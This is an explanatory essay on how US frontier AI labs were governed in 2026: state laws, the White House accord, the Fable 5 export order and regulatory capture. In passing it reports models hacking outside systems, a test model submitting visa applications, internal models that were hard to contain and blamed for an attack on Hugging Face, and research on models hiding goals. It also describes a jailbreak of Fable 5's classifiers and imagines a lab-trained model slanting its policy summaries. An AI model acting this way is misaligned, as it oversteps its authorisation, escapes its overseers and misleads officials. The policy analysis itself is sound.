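California and New York have the main American laws written for frontier labs. Illinois lawmakers passed their own bill in spring 2026, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes.

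California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to companies that train models with more than 10^26 operations. Its main duties fall on those with over $500 million in annual revenue, which must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks and publish a report with each new frontier model. They must tell the state about a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, equal to about 11 minutes of OpenAI's revenue. The law also protects employees who warn about serious risks.

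New York's RAISE Act is similar and takes effect in January 2027. Companies will have 72 hours to report an incident, and the maximum penalty will rise to $3 million for repeat violations. The legislature's original bill would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed the ban.

Both laws mostly hold a lab to a safety plan that it writes itself. Neither lets the state stop a training run, hold the weights or approve a release, so all five decision rights stay with the lab. The laws add publicity and a legal penalty for breaking a promise. This constrains a company that wants to keep the trust of its employees and customers, but it wouldn't stop a lab that openly adopted a weak plan.

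### What Congress might add or remove

The White House wants Congress to override most state AI laws. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to create a team to challenge them in court, but an executive order can't by itself cancel a state statute. In its March 2026 legislative framework, the administration called for broad federal preemption and a "light-touch" approach that relied on existing agencies, according to Latham & Watkins' *Trump Administration Takes Major Steps Toward Comprehensive Federal AI Regulation* (2026). If Congress overrode the state laws without replacing them, it would remove the main binding rules written for frontier labs.

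In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a draft that would have suspended state AI laws for three years and, in return, moved the rules for frontier AI to the federal level, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. On July 23 they introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, with two more sponsors from each party. The House sent it to two committees, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

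The FRONTIER Act would require transparency and independent assessments from companies that spend heavily on AI research, according to a release from Representative Jay Obernolte's office. Counting research spending has an advantage over California's method of counting computing operations. As training methods improve, a company can build a dangerous model with less computing power and might slip below a fixed computing threshold. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* points out that disputes over such definitions have often blocked legislation.

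Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, would go much further. Her draft TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, released in March 2026, would have the Energy Department evaluate advanced models. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Is a Disaster* (2026), developers would have to give the department their code, training data and model weights on request, and could not deploy a model if they refused. The department would also study whether to nationalize the labs. Blackburn's own summary, *Blackburn Releases Discussion Draft of National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), describes the evaluation program but does not mention nationalization.

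A 2025 bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had already proposed such a program. According to the text on congress.wiki, it directed the department to develop oversight options, "including potential nationalization or other strategic measures", in case artificial superintelligence seemed likely to arise. In *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) welcomed the nationalization option as a sign that the senators took superintelligence seriously.

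Blackburn's demand for the weights matters more than the study. It would let the government obtain a copy of any frontier model and block the release of any model it had not received, without buying a share in the lab. A lab under that law would remain private, but the arm's-length description would no longer fit it well.

The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that favors voluntary testing, objects that hackers might steal the weights from the government. Hackers got into Energy Department systems 159 times between 2010 and 2014. In 2025, foreign hackers breached a plant that makes most of the non-nuclear parts for American nuclear weapons. These cases weaken Aschenbrenner's claim that only a government can keep the weights safe. They don't show that private labs would do better against the same attackers, and the foundation concedes that labs' own security sometimes falls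 short.

None of these bills looks close to passing. Lawmakers had become more willing to regulate AI by September, but McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, saw no quick way to pass a law. The AI industry's political spending makes a strict law less likely.

### The White House accord

The administration has preferred agreements with the companies. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed its June 2026 order on reviewing frontier models. On September 29, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (his preferred name for AI) with Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon, which rent computing power to the labs, did not sign.

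The accord asks companies that train and deploy frontier models to set up four layers of controls and audits:

- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behavior during training and use, including whether it hacks into systems its developers did not intend it to enter
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that tests the controls again
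- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure the company acts on them

Large banks have similar layers, but government examiners also inspect the banks and can order changes. The accord creates no legal requirements and contains no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. Vice President JD Vance likewise praised working with the companies instead of regulating them, as Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

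News from the same day showed why the board committee might matter. OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before its models began hacking outside systems, according to a New York Times report that Basu (2026) described in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. A committee that heard directly from safety staff could have overruled the executives, but if it had sided with them, no outside official would have had the power to step in.

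The accord may have more legal force than it appears to. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can sue companies that deceive the public, and it has often used this power against companies that broke their own privacy promises. A lab that falsely claimed to have the four layers could face a similar case. The FTC would find it harder to prove that a lab's controls were too weak, because the accord sets no standard for them.

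Its supporters already disagree about whether it is enough. Amodei, who signed it for Anthropic, called it "a start", while David Sacks, a Trump adviser on AI, treated it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility. The text allows for the measures to become law later.

### The Super Intelligence Force

Five days after the signing, Trump named four officials to lead the Super Intelligence Force, a task force on AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The others are FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, Pentagon technology chief Emil Michael and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

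The task force adopted its charter on October 15, and its answers are due 120 days later, around the middle of February 2027. It asked the president's science advisers to study AI's risks to cybersecurity and infrastructure, its possible use in biological attacks, and "model control and accountability" (Gold, *White House's AI task force gets to work*, 2026). The task force did not discuss new laws or rules at its first meeting. Early reports had described preventing "overregulation" as one of its aims, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026).

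Michael is building a system for labs to report hacks, security breaches and ways around a model's safeguards. The first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications, as Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. The leaders warned that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or a failure to take responsibility, but named no penalty.

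Michael is a problematic choice because he also enforces the Pentagon's ban on Anthropic. A lab might hesitate to report its failures to an official who could use them to justify excluding it from defense work. Aviation has a better system, in which pilots report their mistakes confidentially to NASA, which cannot punish them. The aviation regulator normally waives penalties for those who promptly report an unintentional violation.

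*CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) says Clayton may also let the industry set up its own body to write safety and security standards. He knows this model from his time as chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees FINRA, a self-regulatory organization for stockbrokers. Most firms that sell securities to the public have to join FINRA, which can fine or expel them. No law yet requires a frontier lab to join a similar body, so a lab that disliked the standards could leave.

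### What aviation and nuclear regulators can compel

Airlines, aircraft makers and most American nuclear plants are privately owned, yet their regulators have powers that no official has over a frontier lab. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify a new airliner's design before the plane can carry passengers. After two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people, the FAA grounded the plane for 20 months. When a panel blew off another 737 MAX in 2024, the agency limited Boeing's monthly production of the plane.

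The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses every commercial reactor and keeps its own inspectors at the plants. In 1987 it shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that control room operators had slept on duty, even though nobody had been hurt.

| Power | California's SB 53 | White House accord | FAA | NRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve the product before use | No | No | Yes, by certifying the design | Yes, by licensing the reactor |
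| Inspect the company | No | No, but the company arranges an outside audit | Yes | Yes, with inspectors at each plant |
| Require incident reports | Yes | No, though the task force is building a reporting system | Yes | Yes |
| Order a halt | No | No | Yes, by grounding aircraft | Yes, by shutting down the plant |
| Punish violations | Up to $1 million each | No | Fines and loss of certificates | Fines and loss of the license |

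Officials can sometimes constrain a lab with powers designed for other purposes, as the temporary restriction on Anthropic's Fable 5 showed. But these powers are a poor substitute for a licensing system, because neither the lab nor the public knows in advance when officials will use them.

Legal powers don't help much if the regulator lacks expertise. The FAA let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, and it missed the danger in the software that caused the crashes. An AI regulator would probably rely on the labs even more, because most of the people who understand frontier training work there.

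Self-regulation can still be useful when a strong regulator backs it. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, nuclear companies founded an institute that inspects its members' plants. Its ratings affect their insurance costs, and a company that ignored its advice would risk action by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The accord's outside audits are similar to the institute's inspections, but no regulator like the NRC backs them.

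### A settled arrangement or an early stage?

The current rules probably won't last until AGI. They depend on the companies' cooperation, and the run of hacking incidents has already made lawmakers more willing to act. Barnett and Scher doubted that a light-touch world could last, and they may well be right about rules as light as the current ones. But stricter regulation need not lead to a government takeover. Congress created the FAA in 1958, after a collision over the Grand Canyon killed 128 people, and the airlines stayed private.

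Nuclear power moved away from state ownership. In 1946 Congress gave the government a monopoly on nuclear technology, but it let private companies own licensed reactors from 1954 and the fuel from 1964. Officials had decided that they could control a dangerous material through licenses and inspections, although the government kept the weapons. A similar division for AI would leave the labs with their commercial models and give the government any system it regarded as a weapon. The line between civilian and military uses would be harder to draw for AI than for uranium, because the same model can serve both purposes, while reactor fuel usually needs further enrichment before it can go into a bomb.

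Airport security is a less reassuring precedent for the labs. Private contractors screened American airline passengers until the attacks of September 11, 2001. Congress voted that November to replace them with federal employees, who were doing the work at nearly every commercial airport within a year. The government took over screening, which seemed to have failed, and left the airlines and most other airport business alone.

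If a foreign government stole a frontier model, Congress might respond in the same way and put federal officers in charge of guarding the weights. The lab could keep its owners, its customers and its formal right to decide what to train. But researchers work with the weights every day, so whoever controlled access to the weights would also have considerable influence over the research.

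## Who decides whether a dangerous model is released?

The power to approve a model's release shifted between the labs and the government during 2026, although the labs stayed private and Congress passed no law on the subject. At the start of April, a lab could still decide alone whether to release a model.

### Anthropic holds back Mythos

On April 7, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public. Mythos is a general-purpose model, but it had already found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser (Willison 2026, *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*). Anthropic wanted software makers to fix such flaws before criminals could find them with similar models. It therefore gave Mythos only to selected organizations, including Apple, Microsoft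 and Cisco, through a program called Project Glasswing. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, offered the model only to customers on an approved list (AWS 2026, *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)*).

No law required Anthropic to hold Mythos back, but the government soon had a say in who could use it. Herrera and Nolan (2026) report in *The week that changed AI* that Anthropic consulted security agencies before adding about 40 American software companies to the original 12 partners. The administration later approved a list of 111 more organizations from Anthropic, many of them overseas. Anthropic then told officials it had added about 50 others, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said it quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked, but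 the longer list had damaged officials' trust in the lab.

Anthropic has also withheld later Mythos models from general release. Mythos 5.1 went to "a small set of vetted organizations", according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

### What the June executive order allows

On June 2, President Trump signed an executive order on frontier models, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order told officials to design a voluntary framework within 60 days. Under the framework, a lab can ask whether a model it is developing counts as a "covered frontier model". If it does, the lab can give the government access for up to 30 days and work with officials to choose the first outside users.

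The 30-day period comes before the lab shares the model with those "trusted partners", so the public may have to wait longer. A May draft set the period at 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

The director of the NSA decides which models the framework covers, based on classified tests of their hacking ability. Fortune (2026) reported that companies agreed to the framework in early August, but that the administration did not plan to publish it. Outsiders therefore can't check which models are covered or which companies get early access. Because coverage depends on hacking ability, a model that could help someone make a biological weapon would not be covered if it was poor at hacking.

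CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, examines a wider range of dangers. Under separate voluntary agreements, it tests models before release for risks involving cyberattacks, biology and chemical weapons, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). According to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Microsoft have all submitted models. The agreements let CAISI study a model but give it no power to block its release.

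The order explicitly does not authorize a mandatory system of licenses, preclearance or permits for AI models, but it leaves intact any authority federal agencies already have under other laws. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used its authority over exports to force a model off the market.

### How the government pulled Fable 5

On June 9, Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of Glasswing partners. Fable 5 went to the public with stronger safeguards, including smaller AI systems, called classifiers, that block requests that might help with a cyberattack. A source close to the company said Anthropic had told the government about the launch several times and heard no objection, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

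Amazon, Anthropic's cloud provider and one of its major investors, was testing Fable 5 that week. Its researchers found a jailbreak, a way of prompting the model that gets around its safeguards, and told Anthropic. On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the government's response to Mythos. Jassy told Bessent the same day, but said he was also worried about other labs' models. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

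On June 12, officials told Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the models. According to a source at the company, they called at 1 p.m. and gave it 90 minutes. At 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a license before any foreign national could use either model, inside or outside the United States. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationalities, so it shut off both models for everyone that night.

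The jailbreak may have prompted the order without being the main reason for it. The NSA had been pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5's release, according to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan cite.

The two sides disagreed about how dangerous the jailbreak was. David Sacks, the Trump adviser, said it made a cyber weapon operable and that Amodei had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the technique essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Amazon's report included one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that every model the company later tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce that demonstration. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who read Amazon's report,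 told Axios that the government's response was out of proportion. The public evidence favors Anthropic, but most of it comes from the company or from Moussouris, to whom Anthropic had shown the report.

### Was access to Fable an export?

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department privately tell a company that it needs a license, effective immediately. The department had already used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Rozenshtein (2026) writes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that Lutnick's letter was the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

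The order's legal basis was weak. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the letter cited a regulation on military-intelligence users from certain countries, including China and Russia, but the order covered foreigners from every country. The letter also cited a law that allows temporary controls on emerging technology. Neither the regulation nor the law classifies using a model over the internet as exporting it.

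Under the "deemed export" rule, showing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States can count as exporting it to that person's home country. But a Fable 5 user sees only the model's answers, not its weights. The Commerce Department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. In January, the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many lawmakers thought existing law did not cover it.

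The government's best reply is that a foreign lab can ask a model an enormous number of questions and train its own model on the answers, a process called distillation. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese labs of this. But export rules treat software much as Anthropic would want them to treat models. Giving a foreigner in the United States a finished program does not count as a deemed export, even though an expert can sometimes reconstruct the original code from it.

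A company called Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on June 23. The government lifted the controls a week later, so the courts had little time to settle the question.

### How the Fable ban ended

The government let a set of American organizations use Mythos 5 again on June 26, then lifted the controls on both models on June 30. Fable 5 returned the next day. By then, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time, but it also blocked more harmless coding requests. Anthropic says government researchers at CAISI tested both the new safeguards and the old ones, whose supposed weakness had led to the ban, and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

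According to 9to5Mac, Lutnick wrote in his letter lifting the controls that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with officials on procedures for future releases. Anthropic also promised the government early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, along with staff and computing power to help test them.

Anthropic said in its June 12 statement that government officials should be able to block the release of unsafe models under a law with a fair, transparent process based on technical facts. Lutnick's letter contained no details of the danger.

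### GPT-5.6 and the permission OpenAI did not need

Two weeks after the Fable order, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of government-approved partners, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). It was the first time the US government had asked a company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI agreed to start with about 20 partners. Quartz (2026) reported that Altman told employees the government was approving access "customer by customer".

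CAISI then ran more tests, while OpenAI's technical experts stayed in Washington to answer questions. OpenAI announced a public launch for July 9. A source in Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) called the government's decision a green light, but a White House official objected, "No such permission is required or granted."

The official was right about the law, since the June order rules out licensing. But a lab that expects an export order if it refuses a request is not entirely free to refuse, and OpenAI had just watched the government force a competitor to withdraw its best models within a day. One person familiar with the Fable order had told Axios that it amounted to a "de-facto licensing regime." An administration official had also said that any model at Mythos's level or above would have to go through the administration.

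OpenAI's cooperation does not prove that it was afraid. It had said publicly that a staggered launch was not its preferred approach, but a delay of about two weeks was a small sacrifice for good relations with the White House. A request to hold a model back for a year would be a much better test of whether the arrangement is voluntary.

### The December cryptography disclosure

Labs also have to decide whether to publish dangerous discoveries made by models they have not released. On December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models in recent months, researchers at each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said the weaknesses did not pose an immediate threat to the public or affect the government's newer standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers.

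The companies said they had "promptly reported" the weaknesses to the US government and had consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries, so outsiders can't tell how prompt the reports were. They have also restricted access to the findings and are strengthening safeguards on their commercial and internal models.

According to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026), the NSA gave the first official warning on December 2, when it cited private disclosures from AI companies and called for a faster switch to the newer standards. Eight large technology companies backed the call. After several days of confusing messages and falling cryptocurrency prices, the labs and the administration issued coordinated statements. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, linked the labs' cooperation to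 the promises they had made in the White House accord.

This arrangement was more equal than the Fable order. The government needed the labs' discoveries to protect its own systems, and the labs needed the government to warn other organizations without revealing too much. But the June order did not require the labs to report what their unreleased models found, so the government had to rely on them to volunteer it.

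### Models that never leave the lab

A lab can avoid a release review by keeping a model for its own use. *AI Behind Closed Doors*, by Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), mostly researchers at the safety organization Apollo Research, calls this internal deployment and argues that labs will have growing reasons to do it. A model that can do AI research is especially valuable to its owner because it can help build a better model, which can do still better research. Selling access to such a model could help competitors catch up.

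The report examines two main dangers, neither of which depends on a model's release. A model might secretly pursue goals its developers did not intend while helping to build its successors, or a lab might gain enormous power before the public or the government notices.

The labs already have much stronger models than the ones they sell. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. They said the strongest internal models had been difficult or impossible to contain or control in tests. Many employees no longer believed the models could be released safely. Some wanted to keep future models for internal use, while others thought the companies should stop training new ones.

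An AI model can cause harm outside the company even if it is never released. According to Mills, unreleased models were responsible for the attack on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. An Anthropic spokesperson told her that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and said the company had delayed training a recent model to improve security. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that might slow its releases. Each company decides for itself whether its precautions are good enough.

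The June order does little about models that a lab uses only internally. A lab can ask whether a model "under development" is covered, but the period for government access is tied to a planned release, so it never begins if the lab plans none. Some other laws may reach further. Stix and colleagues reviewed more than 20 enacted or proposed legal texts in the United States and the European Union and found that most used "deploy" in a way that could include internal use. California's SB 53 requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but it does not let the state forbid that use.

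Export controls might also apply more clearly inside a lab than to its customers. Rozenshtein considers model weights the best fit for export law because they are the technology itself. The government could require a license before foreign employees worked with an unreleased model's weights. This requirement would control who did the research but not whether it went ahead, and it could exclude some of the people best able to make the model safer.

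Stix and colleagues recommend that each lab set up a board to oversee internal deployment and a team to monitor it. Labs would test a model for hidden goals before using it, share the results with selected government agencies and limit which employees had access to the model. In return, the government might help them get electricity and better security. Regulators already oversee some work on dangerous pathogens and new chemicals before a product goes on sale. But the recommendations are addressed to the labs, so the labs would still make the final decision unless a law changed that.

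### Lab, cloud provider or state?

| Case in 2026 | Who decided | Cloud provider's part | Government's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April | Anthropic | AWS limited access to approved customers | Advised on partners, then approved a longer list |
| Fable 5, June | Commerce Department | Amazon reported the jailbreak | Imposed export controls, then lifted them |
| GPT-5.6, June and July | OpenAI, under government pressure | AWS was one route to the limited preview | Asked for the limits, approved customers and tested the model |
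| Cryptography findings, December | Anthropic and OpenAI, in consultation with the government | None reported | Advised on disclosure and issued a public warning |
| Models kept inside the labs | The labs | None reported | No general power to approve internal use |

A Cairo Review article suggests that cloud providers may become "quasi-regulators" of frontier AI. Amazon's part in the Fable case only partly supports this. Amazon had the expertise to find the jailbreak and a chief executive who could reach the Treasury secretary, but the Commerce Department made the decision. Anthropic also sold Fable 5 on its own platform and through Google's and Microsoft's clouds, so Amazon could not have kept it off the market by refusing to host it.

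The government had the final say over Fable 5 for 18 days and a strong influence over GPT-5.6 for about two weeks. Both times it used that power to limit access to a model the lab wanted to sell, and it did not try to force a lab to release a model. If the labs reserve their best models for their own research, a veto over releases will give officials little control over the most powerful AI. Officials would need a say in how the labs train and use their models, which is much closer to what Aschenbrenner predicted.

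## Could AI labs capture the state or rival it?

The labs could come to hold all five decision rights in two ways. Under capture, officials keep their legal powers, but companies steer how those powers are used. A lab that rivaled the state would be strong enough to ignore officials. Industries have captured regulators before, though less often than critics allege. No company has rivaled a modern government within that government's territory, so the case that an AI lab could do it rests mainly on what AI might make possible.

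### What would prove capture?

In 1892, Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated the railroads. He wrote that the commission satisfied the public's demand for supervision while the supervision was "almost entirely nominal", and that it would come to share the railroads' views. Critics have quoted the letter ever since as evidence that the railroads captured the commission. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, point out that it shows only what one lawyer with a stake in the matter predicted.

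They define capture as regulation that consistently or repeatedly moves away from the public interest and toward the industry's, because the industry intended this and acted to bring it about. Anyone alleging capture should therefore show three things:

- what the public interest requires, stated clearly enough that someone could prove it wrong
- a shift in policy away from that interest and toward the industry's
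- deliberate action by the industry that plausibly caused a good part of the shift

A company's benefiting from a rule isn't enough to show capture, since good rules often benefit somebody. Carpenter and Moss think the Civil Aeronautics Board probably comes closest to meeting the full standard for capture. The board decided which airlines could fly which routes, and it admitted no new major airline in the 40 years before Congress deregulated the industry in 1978.

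Capture also comes in degrees. Under weak capture, an industry makes regulation worse, but the public is still better off than it would be with no regulation. Strong capture does so much harm that the public would gain if the government scrapped the rules or replaced the agency.

Companies can want more regulation as well as less. An established lab might support expensive safety rules because small competitors couldn't afford to follow them. Other companies try to weaken the rules, which Carpenter and Moss call "corrosive" capture. People in the AI industry suspect each other of both. In October 2025, David Sacks, the Trump adviser, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Anthropic's supporters see the campaign against state AI laws as an attempt to avoid regulation.

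### Campaign money in 2026

AI companies, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to political groups before the November 2026 midterm elections, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026). Much of it went to super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates.

The donors were on opposing sides. A network called Leading the Future wants light regulation and one national law that overrides state laws. Its biggest donors include Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, founders of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). A rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. Anthropic gave $40 million to a nonprofit in that network (Gage, 2026, *The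 AI factions*) but barred it from using the money on elections (Sledge, 2026, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*). The restriction may matter less than it seems to, because a group that receives money for public education can save its other funds for campaigns.

The two networks fought hardest over one seat in Manhattan. Alex Bores, a state legislator who co-wrote New York's RAISE Act, ran for Congress in the June Democratic primary. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result did not give Leading the Future an ally. But an observer quoted in Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) thought a major aim of such spending was "sending a message to other candidates" who might support stricter regulation.

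After the primary, the networks became more cautious. In late October, Sledge found that only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Cryptocurrency super PACs had already favored safe seats. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, explains that they back likely winners to reward loyalty and improve their own record, and that much of their leverage comes from lawmakers' fear of them. The largest crypto network won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favorite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones.

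Voters often can't tell that an ad has anything to do with AI. The Texas Tribune (2026) described an ad from Leading the Future's Republican arm that promoted Chris Gober, a congressional candidate, as a "MAGA warrior" and didn't explicitly mention AI. Gober won the nomination. An ad like this can leave a future member of Congress grateful to the industry, even though it can't change voters' minds about AI policy.

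Gage also describes two smaller groups, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, that campaign against candidates they consider too close to the industry. Some of their money comes from technology workers and teachers' unions.

| Group | What it wants | Results in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Light regulation and one national law | Lost its three main competitive races; won mostly safe seats |
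| Public First | Binding safety rules for frontier labs | Its Democrats won, but most of its Republicans lost |
| Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together | To make AI industry money a liability for candidates | All ten candidates they opposed lost |

Leading the Future's largest loss was in South Carolina, where it spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican Senate candidate Darline Graham. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won.

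These results are limited evidence of the AI groups' influence. Nine of the ten candidates that the two smaller groups opposed were Republicans, and most of them might have lost anyway in an election where Democrats gained more than 40 House seats. The AI groups also supplied only about 2 percent of outside spending. Stan reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million on House and Senate races, while PaidForPolitics' *Scorecard* (2026) counts about $4 billion in outside spending on those elections, including the primaries.

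Gage uses a different tracker, which puts total spending at $72.3 million. Groups favoring stronger safeguards spent $44.4 million of that, compared with $27.9 million from their opponents. These figures cover only federal races. Leading the Future has also funded a group supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, according to the public radio station WYSU (2026). By April, Leading the Future and its affiliates said they had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026).

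In October, Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Companies usually have more influence over issues that voters ignore, and AI is no longer one of them. In a survey Fortune (2026) reported in June, voters ranked AI 29th of 39 issues in importance. In a November exit poll, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their choice. In *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation*, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) caution that more people named other issues, including the cost of living, and that nobody knows how much AI affected the congressional results. The local results were clearer, with voters rejecting data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures.

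### Lobbyists, appointments and advice

The leading labs have reported spending much less on lobbying than their backers have spent on elections. In disclosures to Congress, OpenAI reported $1.76 million for 2024, up from $260,000 the year before, and Anthropic reported $720,000, up from $280,000. Meta, which has many other interests in Washington, reported more than $24 million for 2024. The disclosures leave out some of the most effective contacts, such as a chief executive's direct calls to the Treasury secretary, which may make a lobbyist unnecessary.

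Several officials who work on AI policy came from the technology industry. Scott Kupor, one of the four leaders of the Super Intelligence Force, was managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz, and Sriram Krishnan left the same firm to advise the White House on AI. The firm's two founders are among the largest donors to the campaign for light regulation, and Kupor and Krishnan have both held posts in which they could help it succeed. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, came from Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers.

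In June 2025, the Army made four technology executives part-time lieutenant colonels in its reserve, including OpenAI's Kevin Weil and Meta's Andrew Bosworth, who kept their company jobs. People have also moved from the government to the labs. Paul Nakasone, a former NSA director, joined OpenAI's board in 2024. Elizabeth Kelly, who had led the government institute that later became CAISI, went to Anthropic in 2025.

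An official who hopes to work for a lab may go easy on it. But the government needs people who understand frontier models, and many of them have worked in the AI industry. Someone who has seen a lab cut corners may be harder to fool than a career official. Appointments from the industry show that it has access to the government and make favoritism more plausible, but they don't prove it.

Officials also depend on the labs for information. A lab can influence policy by choosing what to report about a model's training and tests, even if everything it reports is true. CAISI's own testing reduces this dependence, but only for the models that labs submit.

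Labs could also influence the government through the AI it uses. In September 2026, Trump unveiled America.gov, an AI-powered entry point to federal services, as Basu reported. Officials can also use chatbots to summarize bills and draft regulations. If a lab trained its model to describe slightly less favorably any rules that would hurt the company, the model could influence thousands of memos without a lobbyist meeting an official. No public evidence shows that a lab has done this. Researchers could check by asking several companies' models to assess the same bills and comparing the answers.

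### How much of this is capture?

The industry's intent is the easiest part to prove. Stan (2026) reports in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* that the AI super PACs backed by OpenAI's president and Andreessen Horowitz aim to block state AI rules and punish lawmakers who promote them.

Policy has also moved in the direction the labs want. New York dropped its proposed ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models, and the federal government responded to a series of hacking incidents with a voluntary accord. Whether those choices harmed the public is disputed, because some people think frontier models could cause a catastrophe and others think strict rules would mainly delay useful products. Carpenter and Moss would require anyone alleging capture to define the public interest and defend that definition.

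It is harder to show that the industry's money caused these policies, because the Trump administration had its own reasons to favor light regulation. It wanted to beat China and disliked rules written in Democratic states. The White House itself pressed Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, to drop an AI transparency bill. Fiefia openly attacked AI super PAC money and won a seat in the state senate in 2026, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). If officials would have made the same choice without the industry's money, then the industry did not capture them, even though it got what it wanted.

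The government designated Anthropic a supply chain risk and forced Fable 5 off the market. These actions count against strong capture, but both hurt the lab whose politics the administration liked least, and captured officials might well punish a favored company's competitor. A damaging order against a lab whose leaders were on good terms with the president would be stronger evidence of independence. OpenAI's delay of GPT-5.6 provides a little evidence of this kind.

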